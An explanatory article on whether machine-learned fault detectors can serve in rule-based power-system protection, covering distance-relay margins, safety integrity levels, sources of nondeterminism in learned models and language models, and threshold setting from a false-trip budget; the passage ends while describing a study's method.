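# Machine learning inside safety systems built on fixed rules: power-system protection and standard procedures

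## How protection systems, safety margins and written procedures work

A protection system monitors a machine, a plant or a network and acts when a dangerous condition arises. Power grids, chemical plants, railways and aircraft all depend on such systems. Engineers specify in advance the measured value at which each system acts, how long it waits first, and how much error it allows for. Written procedures similarly specify what people should do. In machine learning, a developer supplies examples, an algorithm fits the parameters of a function to them, and the developer accepts the function if it gives the right answer often enough on further examples. A low error rate doesn't show which inputs the function will get wrong. Anyone putting a learned function inside a protection system therefore has to reconcile trust based on specified behavior with trust based on test results. Power-system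 protection is useful for studying this problem because its rules are old, explicit and simple enough to work through by hand.

### Faults, relays and circuit breakers

The dangerous condition on a power line is usually a fault, a short circuit in which current leaves its intended path. Lightning, a branch touching a conductor or the breakdown of old insulation can cause one. The current typically rises far above normal and the voltage nearby collapses. Instrument transformers scale both down to levels that electronics can handle. A protection relay measures them and, when it detects a fault, orders a circuit breaker, a switch built to interrupt fault current, to open. This order is called a trip. Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of machine learning applications in power system protection* that relays act only once the intolerable condition exists, so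 their purpose is to keep faults short rather than prevent them.

Protection systems have to disconnect a fault within milliseconds. Fault current damages equipment and endangers people, but on high-voltage lines the tightest time limit often comes from the generators, which all turn in step with one another. While a fault holds the voltage down, nearby generators cannot deliver their power, but their turbines keep driving them, so they speed up. If the fault lasts too long, they fall out of step and the grid loses them as well. Engineers therefore measure protection times in cycles of the alternating current, each lasting 20 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid. A fast relay detects the fault and signals the breaker in about one cycle, and the breaker needs a few more to open. This is too fast for a person to intervene, so people have to choose the relay's response beforehand through its settings.

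Switching operations produce disturbances that briefly resemble a fault, and a relay can reliably tell the two apart by waiting for the disturbance to die away. In *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System* (2023), a working group of the IEEE Power System Relaying and Control Committee (PSRC) writes that the faster a relay is, the more it tends to operate falsely, and the more secure it is, the slower or less sensitive it tends to be. In protection engineering, security is the degree to which a protection function stays inactive when it should, and dependability is the degree to which it operates when it should.

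Engineers divide the grid into protection zones, each covering a line, a transformer or a set of busbars (the conductors that join circuits in a substation). Primary protection disconnects only the faulty element, as fast as possible. Backup protection covers a wider area and trips after a delay, so that it acts only if the primary relay or its breaker has failed.

### A distance relay on a 40-ohm line

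The simplest relay trips when current exceeds a set value. But fault current depends on which generators are running, so the length of line the relay covers changes from day to day. A distance relay removes most of this variation by also measuring voltage. The ratio of voltage to current is an impedance. Each kilometre of line adds roughly the same impedance, so the ratio indicates how far away the fault is.

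Suppose a distance relay at station A protects a 40-ohm line to station B. Its first zone reaches 80 percent of the line, or 32 ohms, and trips with no added delay. Its second zone reaches 120 percent, or 48 ohms, and trips after 0.3 seconds. *Distance Protection*, an engineering wiki page, lists both percentages as typical.

Suppose a fault halfway along the line draws 1,000 amperes from A. The relay measures 20,000 volts, which gives an impedance of 20 ohms. *Settings Considerations for Distance Elements in Line Protection Applications* (Kasztenny, 2021) describes a comparison that distance relays of every generation make in some form. The relay multiplies the current by the reach setting and subtracts the measured voltage. Ignoring phase angles, 1,000 amperes times 32 ohms is 32,000 volts, and subtracting 20,000 leaves 12,000. The result is positive, so the fault is inside the zone and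 the relay trips at once. The second zone has also detected the fault and started its timer, but the breaker opens long before the timer runs out.

If the fault is instead at 95 percent of the line, the relay at A measures 38,000 volts at the same current, or 38 ohms. The first-zone comparison gives minus 6,000 volts, so that zone does not trip. The second zone includes 38 ohms, so the relay trips if the fault is still there after 0.3 seconds. Meanwhile, the relay at B, at the other end of the line, measures only 2 ohms to the fault and trips immediately. For about 15 cycles, the fault draws current from A alone. GE Vernova's textbook chapter *Line Protection with Distance Relays* gives a formula for how much of the line avoids this delay. If each relay covers P percent of the line at high speed, only the middle 2P − 100 percent gets high-speed tripping from both ends, so 80 percent coverage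 leaves 60 percent of the line. Where that is too little, engineers add a communication link between the two relays.

The first zone stops 8 ohms short of the full 40 because the measuring chain cannot reliably distinguish a fault at 42 ohms from one at 38. A fault at 42 ohms is on the next line, beyond B, where another relay should clear it. If A tripped for that fault, it would disconnect a healthy line. Kasztenny calls this 8-ohm gap a security margin. The second zone extends 8 ohms past B, a dependability margin, so that it covers a fault near B even when the relay reads too high. A fault detected in the second zone may be on either side of B, so A waits before tripping. If the next line's relay clears the fault, A's timer resets, and if the fault persists, A trips as backup. Engineers call this time grading. GE Vernova gives 0.2 to 0.5 seconds as the normal delay for a second zone and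 0.4 to 1.0 for a third, which reaches further to back up the adjoining lines.

The size of the margin comes from a list of errors. Kasztenny allows 5 percent for the voltage transformers, 10 for the current transformers, 5 for imperfect knowledge of the line's impedance, 1 for the relay's steady accuracy and 5 for its behaviour in the first moments of a fault. These add up to 26 percent for faults between phases. The total is 31 percent for faults to ground, where the line data are worse. If every error made the fault look closer, a fault at B would read as 29.6 ohms and the 32-ohm zone would trip falsely. The customary 80 percent setting therefore doesn't cover the worst case and relies on a judgement about what is likely. Kasztenny defends it on the grounds that the errors partly cancel and that current transformers tend to read low at high current, which makes the fault look further away.

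Even a conventional relay has a band of reach settings in which it operates in some tests but not others. To measure the band, Kasztenny recommends replaying many faults at one location, lowering the reach until the relay never operates in repeated tests, then raising it until the relay always does. If those two settings were 31.2 and 32.8 ohms, the band would be 1.6 ohms wide, or 5 percent. Within the band, whether the relay operates can depend on when in the voltage cycle the fault began. This is tolerable because the engineer knows where the band lies and can place the setting well clear of it.

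The margin also holds only under certain conditions. A relay that measures 20 volts and 10 amperes computes 2 ohms, and so does one that measures 1 volt and half an ampere, but 1 volt of interference is a 5 percent error in the first case and a 100 percent error in the second. Such low voltages occur where the source behind the relay is weak compared with the line. *Security criterion for distance zone 1 applications in high SIR systems*, a paper for CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, proposes a calculation for these applications that either confirms the first zone is secure or shows that it needs a change, such as a shorter reach or an added delay.

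### The N-1 rule

Grid operators also keep a safety margin for the whole system. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N elements in service must withstand the loss of any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator, without overloading the rest. Three equal parallel lines that can each carry 500 megawatts may therefore carry only 1,000 between them, because any two must be able to carry the full load if the third fails. If one line fails at that load, the other two are full, and the operator has to reroute power or change generation before the grid can withstand another loss.

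Every trip uses up some of this margin, even a false trip that removes no fault. The rule also assumes that losses happen one at a time, which fails when one condition causes many relays to trip wrongly together. An impedance relay trips when the ratio of voltage to current falls below its setting, whatever the cause. Heavy load current combined with low voltage gives a small ratio, just as a distant fault does, so GE Vernova warns that no zone should ever reach so far that it operates on load. This happened on a large scale in the North American blackout of August 2003. According to Layton, in an engineering course on the event, many of the key lines that tripped in a span of under five minutes did so because impedance relays responded to overloads, with no fault on the lines they protected. The speed of those trips helped spread the collapse beyond the Cleveland-Akron area.

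### Safe states and safety integrity levels

Outside the grid, engineers describe protection in terms of functional safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission defines in its general standard, IEC 61508, and in IEC 61511, the version for process plants. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it in one, with respect to a particular hazard. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* divides the system that performs this function into detectors, a logic solver and actuating items such as valves or brakes. On a power line, these correspond to the instrument transformers, the relay and the breaker.

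The standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they may fail dangerously. The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that a function fails when it has to act. It applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the measure is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

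| Level | Probability of failure on demand | As a fraction of demands | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

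Each level is ten times as demanding as the one below it. IEC (2003), the first edition of IEC 61511, describes single functions at SIL 4 as rare in process plants and tells designers to avoid needing them where they reasonably can. The figures cover random failures, such as a valve sticking through wear, whose rate engineers can estimate, but not systematic failures, which come from a wrong specification or a design mistake and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC concedes that nobody can put a statistical rate on systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

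The process standard also lists "false trip failure" as another name for a safe failure. Calling this failure safe makes sense in many plants, where a shutdown valve that closes without cause stops production but hurts nobody. Even there, designers must specify a maximum rate of spurious trips. On a grid, the name would mislead, because a line that opens without cause shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, and a generator that disconnects leaves the others to make up the lost power.

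A power grid's protection has no default output that is harmless in every case, as the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 showed. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records a total loss of supply in Spain and Portugal. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the panel's three key events were all disconnections due to overvoltage, first in Granada, then in Badajoz, then across several provinces at once. The causes of individual trips were less clear at first. Modern Power Systems, reporting the panel's account of the sequence, attributed some trips in the last group to overvoltage protection and gave the cause of most as unknown. Automatic load shedding, the standard remedy when generation falls short, then disconnected customers. It failed to stop the collapse because the problem was high voltage,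 which removing load tends to raise further. Staying connected was not safe either, because overvoltage destroys equipment. The grid fits Rausand's description of systems for which a safe state exists only as long as someone or something keeps controlling them.

### Written procedures

When there are minutes rather than milliseconds to respond, people act, and organisations specify their actions in advance in standard operating procedures. Safety engineers treat these procedures as part of the protection. The IEC counts an administrative procedure, such as an emergency plan, as a protection layer alongside relief valves and automatic shutdowns, and Rausand's list of layers includes alarms with a defined operator response.

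A procedure for putting a line back into service after a trip, for example, begins with entry conditions that must hold before anyone may use it: the line is dead, the relay's record is available, and no breaker defect has been reported. The operator then follows the steps in order: read the record, confirm that the breakers at both ends are open, energise the line from one end, check the voltage, and only then close the breaker at the other end. A hold point between two of these steps stops work until a named person gives a release. Here the field supervisor must confirm that every crew has left the line and removed its earthing connections, and the control room may not skip this confirmation to save time.

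An escalation path covers cases in which the steps fail. If the line trips again as soon as the operator energises it, the operator makes no further attempt and passes the decision to the shift manager, who may bring in a protection engineer. Finally, a record shows who did what, when, and on which readings, so that an auditor can later compare the actions with the written procedure. Rausand similarly asks that any protection layer be designed to make regular checking easy. As with the relay's settings, a reviewer can read the procedure in advance and work out what should follow from a given condition.

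### From measurements to a score, and from a score to a decision

A learned fault detector is a classifier, and the PSRC working group observes that practically every relay already is one too. A relay computes a feature of the measurements, such as an impedance, and uses a threshold to separate "fault" from "no fault". In the distance relay, an engineer chose both the feature and the threshold, and 32 ohms corresponds to a place on the line.

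In a trained classifier, training determines the feature that is compared with the threshold. The program takes a short window of current and voltage samples, multiplies them by numerical weights, adds the products and passes the sums through simple non-linear functions. It usually repeats this over several layers to produce a single score, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled examples so that faults tend to score high and everything else low. The score only ranks inputs and need not be a true probability. An engineer then picks the threshold. At 0.9, a window that scores 0.93 produces a trip and one that scores 0.88 does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would catch the second window too, along with some harmless disturbances that score between 0.8 and 0.9.

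Comparing the score with the threshold is as fixed a rule as any in the distance relay, and a network with frozen weights will normally return the same score for the same samples. But a score of 0.9 does not correspond to a place on the line or a physical quantity, so an engineer cannot list the sources of error, add them up and set the threshold with a known safety margin. The working group similarly objects that the quantities such models compute often lose their direct relation to the physics. It opposes replacing proven methods without clear justification, though it favours learned methods as a complement where the physical models are imprecise or missing. Porawagamage and colleagues, who are more hopeful about the technology, concede that a model's irregular boundary between fault and no fault can cause it to misclassify particular cases even when its overall performance is satisfactory.

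## What deterministic and probabilistic mean for a safety function

A common objection to learned functions in protection is that a safety function must be deterministic and machine learning is probabilistic. Both words cover several properties, and a trained network has some of them. "Deterministic" can mean any of the following:

- Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output.
- Bounded response time: the output always arrives within a known time.
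- Full specification: somebody has stated in advance what the output should be for every input.
- Foreseeable failure: engineers can say beforehand under which conditions the function will fail, and can explain a failure afterwards.

A distance relay has all four properties to a large degree. A fault detector with frozen weights is repeatable and can respond within a bounded time, but nobody has fully specified its behaviour, and its failures are hard to foresee.

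### Repeatability

A trained detector's arithmetic involves no chance, so a recorded window that scores 0.93 today will score 0.93 tomorrow on the same device with the same software. But two short circuits at the same place produce different samples if they begin at different points of the voltage cycle, and their scores may fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Conventional relays behave the same way inside the narrow band of settings that Kasztenny recommends measuring.

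People who call such a detector probabilistic are usually referring to its error rate. Suppose it misclassifies 10 of 1,000 test windows. If the developer replays the set, the same ten windows fail again, so the 1 percent error rate isn't each window's chance of failing. Chance is involved only because nobody knows which windows the grid will produce next.

Language models are different because their outputs can vary between identical requests. A language model is a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. This random draw, called sampling, is one reason the outputs vary. The user can remove this randomness by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, or by setting a parameter called temperature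 to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

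The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor that repeats one multiplication on the same data returns exactly the same result each time. But a server handles requests from many users in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the order of addition can change when the same request is repeated. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the rounding differences spread through the layers of the network and from one token to the next until they change the output. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which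 one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many parts, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

This variation at temperature zero is largely an engineering choice, because developers can prevent it with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

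Repeatability holds only for a given combination of model, software and hardware. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change a language model's responses significantly. A manufacturer who moves a fault detector to a new processor has a milder form of this problem, because a window that scores within a rounding error of the 0.9 threshold may cross it. The manufacturer therefore has to replay the old test records on the new device.

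### Response time

A relay that reaches the right decision after 200 milliseconds has failed if the breaker had to open within a few cycles. Safety regulators treat timing as a separate requirement. For example, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on real-time safety computers recommends timing analyses that prove a system will meet its deadlines.

A simple network suits this kind of analysis because it performs the same operations on every window. A detector with 100,000 weights needs roughly 100,000 multiplications and additions per window. A processor that completes 100 million of these a second takes about a millisecond, whether or not the window contains a fault. Conventional software with many branches can take longer on some inputs than on others, so the network's timing may be easier to analyse. The engineer still has to add the time needed to collect the samples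 and allow for the processor's other tasks.

A language model runs its whole network for every token it produces, and on a shared server it also waits while the server handles other users' requests. Its response time therefore varies with the length of the answer and the load on the server. An operator could limit the response time by reserving a server and capping the answer's length, but that limit would suit only decisions that take seconds or minutes, such as those in a written procedure.

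### Specification and foreseeable failure

A frozen network's weights fully determine its output for every possible input, but a reviewer has no independent statement of what that output should be. The first zone of the distance relay has such a statement: trip if the measured impedance is below 32 ohms. This rule covers every window because the relay first reduces each window to an impedance. A learned detector might instead take 20 samples each of three currents and three voltages, or 120 numbers. If each number could take only ten values, there would be 10¹²⁰ possible windows. The training examples give the right output for perhaps a few thousand of them. For all the others, the detector's output depends on how the training algorithm happened to fit the examples.

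A conventional relay often fails under conditions that an engineer can name, such as a weak source or a heavily loaded line, and the engineer can calculate how far each one shifts the measured impedance. The PSRC working group writes that physics-based relays fail "predictably", while learned methods tend to perform poorly on fault signatures absent from their training. It adds that engineers can more easily understand, and so correct, the failures of physics-based methods. If a relay trips on heavy load, an engineer can shorten its reach and work out which distant faults it will no longer cover. A developer can add a window that a network misclassified to the training set and retrain, but retraining changes many weights at once and may cause the network to misclassify windows it previously got right.

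The working group offers no failure statistics for this comparison, and "predictably" somewhat overstates how predictable modern relays are. The group describes a microprocessor relay as basically an industrial computer, with settings for direction, phase selection and blocking logic as well as reach. It also calls the design of some protection schemes for complex grids a combination of science and art, in which different engineers reach different solutions. The specification of a conventional relay is therefore less complete than the 32-ohm rule suggests. But an engineer can still read the relay's logic and settings and trace a false trip to one of them, which is rarely possible with the weights of a neural network.

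### Random and systematic failure

Adding an identical backup reduces random hardware failures but not systematic ones. Suppose a shutdown valve fails to close on one demand in 100. If a plant puts two such valves in series and they fail independently, both fail on only one demand in 10,000. Now suppose a neural network misses one fault in 100, and a utility adds a second relay with a copy of the same network and the same measurements. Both copies miss the same faults, so the pair still misses one in 100.

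According to the PSRC working group, one difference between software and hardware is that redundancy cannot improve reliability if the software components are identical. NRC staff guidance on digital control systems in nuclear plants similarly warns that a plant condition can trigger latent defects in the redundant parts of a safety system, and that the plant may then lose the safety function altogether. Two separately trained networks would share fewer errors than two copies, but their errors may not be independent, because a window that is hard for one may be hard for the other.

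A model error is therefore systematic in the way it recurs, but its cause fits the definition less neatly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard distinction between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault here is a defect in the system, not a short circuit. An error is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a failure is the resulting departure from the required behaviour. With ordinary software, an investigator can usually trace the failure back to a wrong line of code or a wrong requirement. When a model misclassifies a window, the defect may be a gap in the training data, a wrong label or a slightly misplaced boundary, and there may be no single thing to repair.

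Systematic failures can still look random in service, because the conditions that trigger them arrive irregularly. A detector may get 1 percent of the windows it meets wrong, but that rate depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the detector. It can jump when a new wind farm connects or a storm produces many unusual faults in one night. The IEC's refusal to put a statistical rate on systematic failures reflects this difficulty. Machine-learning developers do quote a rate, assuming that their test data have the same mix of conditions as the data in service. Even when that assumption holds, demonstrating a very low rate takes a great deal of testing.

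Most model errors also escape the self-tests that protect digital equipment. Erwin, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *FERC Risk-Informed Decision Making Applied to Digital Protection Systems*, describe how IEC 61508 divides dangerous failures into those that self-testing can detect and those that it cannot. If messages between two devices stop arriving, the receiving device can raise an alarm and a technician can repair the link. A model that misses a fault triggers no such alarm, because the processor, memory and program are all working as built. Its errors are therefore undetectable under this division, unless something outside the model checks its output.

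### An argument against learned safety functions

These distinctions make it possible to state the case against learned safety functions precisely:

1. A safety function must act as specified throughout its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which its supplier claims that it works.
2. A learned function has examples in place of a full specification.
3. An average error rate does not identify the inputs on which a function fails.
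4. Therefore a learned function cannot serve as a safety function.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold a stricter view. In the dependable computing tradition they describe, engineers must understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning.

The usual reply to the first premise is that safety regimes already accept some probability of failure. A SIL 2 function may fail on as many as one demand in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby note that aviation aims for 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour rather than zero. The 80 percent reach of a distance relay also carries some risk, since the measuring errors could in principle add up to more than the margin.

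This reply works against the demand that a safety function never fail, but it supports learned functions less than it seems to, because the SIL figures cover random failures. To prevent systematic failures, the standards rely mainly on careful specification, design and review. A developer who measures a 0.5 percent error rate and claims that the network meets SIL 2 is applying an allowance for random failures, such as worn valves, to design defects. The comparison with measuring error has a similar weakness, because nobody can list the errors in a network's score as Kasztenny does for a relay's reach.

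A risk-informed regulator would accept a probability of failure, but would first need to know what kinds of fault a detector misses. Erwin and colleagues, who include engineers from the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and a relay manufacturer, want to apply risk-informed regulation to protection systems. They cite its use by the NRC, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, and by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for dams. NASA defines a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. A missed fault near the far end of a line does little harm if a backup relay clears it 0.3 seconds later, while one beside a power station may throw generators out of step. Two detectors with the same error rate can therefore carry very different risks if they miss different kinds of fault.

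A safety function that acts as specified doesn't guarantee safety. Many of the relays that spread the blackout of August 2003 responded to overloads as their settings required.

The second premise is true of how networks learn, but a developer can also write requirements that don't depend on the training examples. This is easier in protection than in image recognition, where nobody can write down what makes a picture show a pedestrian. Physics defines a short circuit, and a simulation can place one at any point on a line and label the resulting window correctly. An engineer can therefore specify the task ("trip for any short circuit on the first 80 percent of the line") even though nobody can specify the right score for every window in advance. Developers can sometimes also prove that a network meets particular requirements over a range of inputs.

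Protection engineers don't yet have an agreed way to turn such requirements into a test. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) explains that utilities trust conventional relays after type tests under standards such as IEC 60255, and that no comparable basis exists for learned functions. It proposes that every study state seven things: the protection objective, the physical system, the available measurements, the time allowed for a decision, the targets and valid samples, the training and validation method, and the outputs to report. Together these would describe much of an operating envelope, but the framework is a reporting scheme for research, and the paper doesn't claim that it amounts to certification.

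The third premise is hard to dispute, and the paper's own case study can illustrate it. A small neural network located simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt double line with a mean absolute error of 10.2 percent of the line's length. On the 40-ohm line, this would be about 4.1 ohms, well inside the 8-ohm margin. But nine errors of 1 ohm and one of 32 ohms also average 4.1 ohms, and the large error could make a fault at the far end of the line appear close to the relay.

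The PSRC working group's warning about scale also doesn't separate wrong operations from missed ones. The group estimates that a learned scheme with a 99.9 percent success rate would cause dozens of wrong or missed operations a day if utilities deployed it widely across a major grid. At one failure per thousand decisions, that requires tens of thousands of decisions a day. But the group reports only about 2,000 faults a year on the lines above 220 kilovolts in China's State Grid, or fewer than six a day. Most of the decisions would therefore have to involve harmless disturbances or faults at lower voltages. Without knowing how the 0.1 percent divides between wrong and missed operations, a grid operator can't tell whether the result would be many unnecessary disconnections or a few dangerous faults left on the grid.

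Developers can report errors separately for each fault location, fault resistance and source strength. If the errors cluster in a region that an engineer can describe, the utility can exclude that region from the operating envelope. The remaining errors matter more on a grid than their average rate suggests, because neighbouring relays measure the same disturbance and may all fail at once if they use the same neural network. The N-1 rule covers the loss of only one element.

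Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if safety depends on the learned function alone. Bloomfield and Rushby don't assume this, and they want engineers to trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned function might also be used where its errors do little harm. But the argument does rule out the common shortcut of accepting a learned safety function because its average error rate is low.

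### Two questions from relay engineers

A relay already consists of features and a threshold, so the PSRC working group asks why a learned function should be any better than the relay it replaces. The group asks why a learned method would produce a more dependable and secure classifier if it uses the same features as the relay. It also asks why the method would work better if it uses more complex features with no transparent relation to the physics and takes its thresholds from data alone.

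A reasonable answer to the question about shared features is that a relay and a network may receive the same samples, but a distance element reduces them to an impedance and discards the rest. Heavy load and a distant fault can both give a small impedance, but a fault changes the current abruptly, while load usually grows gradually. A classifier that uses both the impedance and its rate of change can therefore distinguish some cases that look the same by impedance alone. The group concedes that learning algorithms have proved better than people at finding patterns in large datasets. Its question is still a valid objection where the extra information is easy to describe, because an engineer could then add it to a conventional relay as another rule.

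The question about opaque features is harder to answer because the answer depends on how well the training data match the real grid. The group observes that real faults often have different signatures from simulated ones. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 studies and concluded that models often achieve high accuracy on simulated data but lack sufficient validation under real conditions. Only 16 percent of the studies used real-world data. A complex feature that separates faults from harmless events in a simulation may be a real property of faults or a peculiarity of the simulator, and a high score on more simulated data cannot show which it is.

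The group also complains that many papers treat a relay as if it worked alone. On the 40-ohm line, the second zone at A waits 0.3 seconds because an engineer knows which faults the next line's relay will clear, and how fast. If a utility replaced that relay with a neural network whose reach nobody could state in ohms, the engineer would no longer have a firm basis for the delay at A. The engineer who sets the neighbouring relays therefore needs a full specification as much as the reviewer does.

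### Inverter-based generation

The changing grid is the strongest reason to look beyond fixed settings. Engineers developed conventional protection for grids fed by large rotating generators, which drive several times their normal current into a short circuit. Solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current by rapid switching. An inverter's components cannot tolerate large overloads, so its control software limits the current, often to little more than the normal maximum.

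Suppose a line carries up to 600 amperes in normal service, and an overcurrent relay trips at 1,000. Rotating generators might feed 4,000 amperes into a fault. If inverters replace them and limit the current to 1.2 times the normal maximum, the fault draws only 720 amperes and the relay doesn't trip. The engineer could lower the setting to 700, but that is only 100 amperes above full load and 20 below the fault current. The PSRC working group says conventional schemes work best when the conditions that call for a trip differ greatly from all others, and in this example the difference between full load and fault current has shrunk from 3,400 amperes to 120.

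A distance relay is less affected because it divides voltage by current, but it isn't immune. Interference matters more when signals are weak, and the relay also relies on the phase angle between voltage and current, which during a fault now depends partly on the inverter's control software. Rooftop solar adds another difficulty by feeding power into local lines from what used to be the receiving end. In their 2025 review, Oelhaf and colleagues write that threshold-based methods designed for fault current in one direction are hard to keep selective, sensitive and fast under these conditions. The PSRC working group also expects that static settings may not be enough as the grid becomes more dynamic.

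This weakens the comparison that favours conventional relays. On a grid full of inverters, a fixed threshold is still fully specified but may no longer separate faults from normal operation. A learned function would not necessarily do better. An engineer who knows the inverters' current limit can calculate that the old relay will miss a 720-ampere fault. For a neural network trained on faults fed by rotating generators, the same change would cause distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in service, and no similar calculation would show which faults the network will now miss. Training on simulated inverter faults helps only if the simulation reproduces the control software of the installed inverters.

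Better measurements may solve some of these problems without machine learning. In the 2026 case study, Oelhaf and colleagues tested a conventional method that locates faults from synchronised measurements at both ends of the line, and it outperformed the learned locators. It had more information than the learned locators, and the measurements were clean, so the result doesn't show that its calculation is better. But it suggests that a utility with a poorly performing relay should consider adding a second measuring point before considering a neural network.

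## Missed trips and false trips in learned fault detectors

A utility considering a learned detector needs to know how often it misses faults and how often it trips without one. For a detector that classifies short windows of measurements, engineers can measure dependability by the missed-trip rate, the share of windows recorded during a fault that the detector misses. They can measure security by the false-trip rate, the share of windows without a fault that it flags as faults. A trip here means only that the detector's score reached its threshold. A complete relay would apply further logic before ordering a breaker to open.

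### What accuracy and AUC-ROC hide

Many papers on learned detectors report accuracy, the share of all windows that the detector classifies correctly. Accuracy combines missed trips and false trips, and it mostly reflects performance on whichever kind of window is more common. If 9,900 windows contain no fault and 100 do, a detector that never trips is 99 percent accurate.

Oelhaf and colleagues faced this problem in the case study for their 2026 reporting framework, where a model had to identify the type of any fault that began within a window. No fault began in 89.7 percent of the windows, so a program that always output "none" would have been 89.7 percent accurate without identifying a single fault. They therefore used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's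 predictions of that class that are correct. Always outputting "none" gives a macro-F1 of only about 0.09 out of 1.

Another popular measure, AUC-ROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of fault windows detected against the false-trip rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen window without a fault. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

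Protection uses only a small part of this curve. If a utility accepts at most one false trip per 1,000 windows, only the leftmost thousandth of the graph matters, and that strip can add at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that caught no faults within this limit and every fault just beyond it would be useless but have an AUC-ROC of 0.999.

### Setting a threshold from a false-trip budget

The alternative is to fix the acceptable false-trip rate first, as a budget, and then choose the threshold that misses the fewest faults within it. If MTR(τ) and FTR(τ) are the missed-trip and false-trip rates at threshold τ, and α is the budget, the rule is:

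*minimise MTR(τ) subject to FTR(τ) ≤ α*

Suppose a developer has 10,000 windows without a fault and a false-trip budget of 1 in 1,000, so at most ten of those windows may trip the detector. The developer sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score among them, say at 0.87. Every fault window that scores below 0.87 is then a missed trip. A higher threshold would leave part of the budget unused and could only add missed trips. Some threshold always satisfies the budget, because a detector whose threshold lies above every score never trips, although it also misses every fault.

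The engineers who know the line should set the budget, because setting it means judging how much harm each kind of error would do. Limiting false trips and then minimising missed ones makes sense where backup protection will clear a missed fault. Beside a power station, where a missed fault does more harm, an engineer might prefer to limit missed trips and minimise false ones.

### Four detectors on 9,022 simulated faults

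Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, applied this rule to three learned detectors and a simple reference, with a budget of 1 in 1,000. They used PROTECT-90, a public collection of 9,022 simulated episodes that each last one second and contain one short circuit (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, *PROTECT-90*, 2026). The simulated network runs at 90 kilovolts and has three substations, with two parallel lines between each neighbouring pair. The simulator records three voltages and three currents at each of eight relay locations, 6,400 times a second. Between episodes, it varies the line lengths from 10 to 60 kilometres and the fault resistance from 0.1 to 10 ohms. It also varies the load, the strength of the sources and the lines in service.

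The detectors classified windows of 20 milliseconds, one cycle of the alternating current, with a new window every 2.5 milliseconds. The study calculated the false-trip rate from windows that ended before the fault began or at least 20 milliseconds after it cleared. It calculated the missed-trip rate from "developed-fault" windows, which ended during the fault, except for the first window to include any of the fault. That onset window may contain only a millisecond or two of fault current, so the study reported it separately.

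The most successful detector was a gradient-boosted tree, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It used 304 features calculated from the signals, such as the average size of each current and its high-frequency energy. A convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along the signals, used the raw waveforms. Logistic regression, the simplest learned method, used the same 304 features but could only combine them in a weighted sum. The reference detector measured the imbalance between the three phase currents, which real relays also use.

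The researchers used each fifth of the episodes in turn as the test set and chose the threshold on 15 percent of the remaining episodes. They kept all windows from an episode in the same set, since a detector could otherwise score well by recognising an episode from its training data. They ran this procedure three times with different random starting points and averaged the 15 results.

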